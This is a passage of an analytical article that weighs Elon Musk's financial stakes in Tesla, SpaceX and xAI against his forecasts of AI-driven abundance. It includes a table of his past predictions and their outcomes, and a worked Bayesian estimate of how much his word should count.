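Tesla's share price depends even more on products it barely sells yet. In the third quarter its net profit fell 43% from a year earlier, to $787 million. At that quarterly profit, Tesla would need more than 500 years to earn its early-December market value of $1.62 trillion. Investors must therefore expect something much more profitable than today's car business. Musk wrote in September 2025 that about 80% of Tesla's value would come from Optimus.

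Tesla's revenue from cars fell 3%, but its gross margin on them, excluding emissions credits sold to other carmakers, rose from 15.4% to 18.1%, so the car business isn't collapsing. Profits fell largely because Tesla increased its research spending by 69% as it puts more of its resources into self-driving, robots and AI.

R&D World describes how Tesla tried to shift attention to robots and driverless taxis in 2025, after car deliveries dropped 13% in the second quarter. Musk's forecast of a billion humanoids fits that effort well. If Tesla made a tenth of them and sold each for $30,000, it would take in $3 trillion.

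Many investors also expected SpaceX to buy Tesla. Musk said in October 2026 that merging the companies was "a good idea", but that he couldn't take part in the talks because of a conflict of interest. Special committees at both companies negotiated instead. On 7 December the companies announced they had failed to agree on price and other terms. Tesla's shares opened more than 12% lower, a loss of over $190 billion, while SpaceX's fell 2.6%. Berkowitz (2026), in *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms*, cautions that the announcement could be part of the negotiation, since Musk controls both companies.

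Musk's conflict of interest gave him reasons to want both a low and a high price for Tesla. He owns a larger share of SpaceX than of Tesla, so he would lose if SpaceX overpaid for Tesla. But if a takeover had valued Tesla at $2 trillion or more, he would presumably have earned part of his pay award without Tesla delivering any robots.

### What federal policy could mean for both companies

Stricter rules on AI could cost Musk a lot. A limit on how fast frontier models may advance would apply to xAI directly. It could also reduce how much computing power other AI companies want to rent. Anthropic's contract would protect SpaceX for a while, but SpaceX is already spending heavily on capacity for future customers.

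Tesla depends more immediately on the government's approval. American carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards. The road safety regulator sent Tesla 21 requests about how it certified the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla reportedly asked for more time and got only 30 days. If the regulator rejected Tesla's answers, it could delay the Cybercab even if the software drives well.

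The federal government has already hurt Tesla without regulating AI. Other carmakers used to buy credits from Tesla to avoid fines for missing fuel-economy targets. In 2025 Trump signed a law that cut those fines to zero. By the third quarter of 2026, Tesla's income from credits had fallen 73% in a year, to $113 million.

The government is also a major SpaceX customer, accounting for about a fifth of the company's business at the time of its first public filing, according to Semafor. Musk has good commercial reasons to stay friendly with Trump, and these may have affected which half of his views on AI he mentioned at the White House.

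### What his interest does and doesn't show

A roofer who says that a roof will leak by winter may want to sell a new one. That gives the owner a good reason to get a second opinion or look at the tiles herself, but it doesn't show that the roof is sound.

Anyone can check Musk's claim that machines that build more machines could make an economy grow very fast. Economists with no stake in Tesla have worked through the mathematics and found that the claim holds if machines can do everything. Musk's financial interest is irrelevant to that claim, but it matters when he says Optimus will be useful by the end of 2027, because outsiders can't inspect the robot and have to rely on him.

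His financial stake in Optimus and xAI also can't explain where the prediction came from. He was already predicting plentiful goods and some kind of basic income in February 2017, before Tesla announced Optimus in 2021 and before xAI was founded in 2023. The timing is fairly good evidence that he believes the general idea, although he already stood to gain from optimism about AI because Tesla was selling cars on the promise that they would one day drive themselves.

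It is weaker evidence for the current version of the prediction, which includes a high income and specific dates. Musk began giving dates in late 2025, around the time shareholders approved his award. Rapid progress in AI could also explain the change, so the timing doesn't prove much.

In September 2026, Musk supported a slowdown that could cost him money, which also suggests he was sincere. But a slowdown would give xAI time to catch up with its rivals, and he was agreeing with the head of one of SpaceX's largest customers. He had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause less than two weeks after incorporating xAI.

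His remark that he would be fine with paying "trillions in tax" deserves more weight, because one of the world's largest shareholders has no obvious selfish reason to say it. It may have been easy to say, though, since no such tax seemed likely to pass.

### Musk's forecasts and what happened

Many of Musk's forecasts are specific enough to check. The ones below come from his posts, earnings calls and public appearances. They aren't a random sample, and they may overrepresent his misses, which people tend to remember.

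| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Cars** | | |
| 2014 | Tesla will make 500,000 cars a year by 2020 | Met, with about 510,000 |
| October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Missed. A customer reported a coast-to-coast trip without interventions around New Year 2026, while supervising the car |
| July 2017 | 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017 | Six months late |
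| November 2017 | A new Roadster sports car in 2020 | Missed. Tesla now plans to start production in 2028 |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Missed. Tesla gave its first paid rides in June 2025 |
| October 2024 | Cybercab in production before 2027 | Met. It began carrying passengers in September 2026 |
| January 2025 | Paid driverless rides in Austin in June 2025 | On time, but with a Tesla employee in each car |
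| July 2025 | Robotaxis for half the US population by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| **Robots** | | |
| August 2021 | An Optimus prototype in 2022 | Met |
| April 2022 | Optimus in production in 2023, he hoped | Missed. Tesla started its high-volume line in the third quarter of 2026 |
| July 2024 | High production of Optimus for other companies in 2026, he hoped | Missed. He now expects the first outside deliveries around the end of 2027 |
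| March 2025 | About 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 | Missed |
| **AI** | | |
| July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans in less than five years | Missed |
| March 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single human in 2025 | Missed, though AI beat nearly everyone in some maths and programming contests |
| May 2024 | A supercomputer with 100,000 AI chips by autumn 2025 | About a year early |
| Mid-2024 | xAI's Grok 3 model by the end of 2024 | Two months late |

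Musk clearly met four of these sixteen forecasts and partly met a fifth. Most of the things he predicted eventually arrived or are getting closer, so he is usually better at predicting what his companies will make than when they will make it. It is hard to prove him wrong about what they will make, though, because something that hasn't arrived yet may still do so.

Musk's forecasts have fared best when his companies had to build a lot of something engineers already understood, such as electric cars or a data centre. The Roadster is an exception, probably because Tesla had more important things to do. His forecasts have fared worst when software had to learn something no machine could yet do reliably. To build a useful humanoid robot, Tesla has to solve both kinds of problem.

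Musk's date for selling Optimus to other companies has slipped. In July 2024 he forecast sales by the end of 2026, at most 29 months away. In October 2026 his date was around the end of 2027, still about 14 months away, so Tesla had got only 15 months closer in 27 months. At that rate, the first deliveries would come in late 2028. Two forecasts are far too few for a reliable trend, but they suggest adding about a year to his latest date.

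Musk's forecast of a billion robots by 2036 could need a much larger correction. He predicted a fleet of a million robotaxis, and Tesla took more than three times as long as he had allowed just to offer its first paid rides. The Model 3 took about twice as long as he forecast. Even doubling his ten-year timeline for the robots would move the billionth to 2046. However, his 2014 forecast for car production, which looked six years ahead, came true on time.

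### Why his record on AI looks better than his record on robots

Other people's recent forecasts of AI have erred in the opposite direction, by being too cautious. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and the general public underestimated it the most, but AI experts did too. Todd was more optimistic than most, yet he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

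Company leaders, by contrast, were only slightly too optimistic. The people with the most to gain from AI seem to have made more accurate forecasts than many who had no such interest, which is a good reason not to dismiss Musk's forecasts because of what he owns.

His early dates for AI may also turn out to be less wrong than the late dates of others. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047. A few months later, Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human in 2025. Those milestones aren't quite the same, but if something like both arrives before 2036, Musk's date will have been closer. If it arrives in 2030, for example, he will have been about five years too early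 and the researchers 17 years too late.

Todd's results support Musk's forecasts about robots much less, because they are about AI models and the companies that sell them. In the same period, Tesla missed its target of 5,000 robots, and Musk's date for selling Optimus to other companies slipped by about a year. Faster progress in AI evidently wasn't enough to solve the problems with Optimus's hands quickly. It could still help a lot later, if better AI can design the hardware.

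### How much his word adds

A prediction is stronger evidence when the forecaster would be unlikely to make it if it were false. Musk is an optimist and sells robots, so he might predict abundance whether or not it is coming. Suppose there is a 90% chance he would predict it if it were coming and an 80% chance if it weren't. Someone who thinks abundance by the 2040s has a 20% chance should then raise that to only about 22% after hearing his prediction.

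The same prediction from Acemoglu would be much more informative. Suppose there were a 50% chance he would make it if abundance were coming, and only a 10% chance if it weren't. The 20% should then rise to about 56%. These numbers are invented, but almost any realistic ones would give a similar contrast.

Musk's forecasts of how far AI will go should therefore carry a little weight, because he took the possibility of very fast progress seriously before most experts did. On when the robots will be ready, Tesla's deliveries to paying customers will be much better evidence than his forecasts, which should carry almost no weight.

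He has even less of a record on whether everyone would receive a high income, because that depends on governments. The nearest test was DOGE, his cost-cutting drive. Before it began, he said he could cut at least $2 trillion from the federal budget. By April 2025 he expected to save $150 billion, and total federal spending rose that year. The government never sent out the cheques that the savings were supposed to fund.
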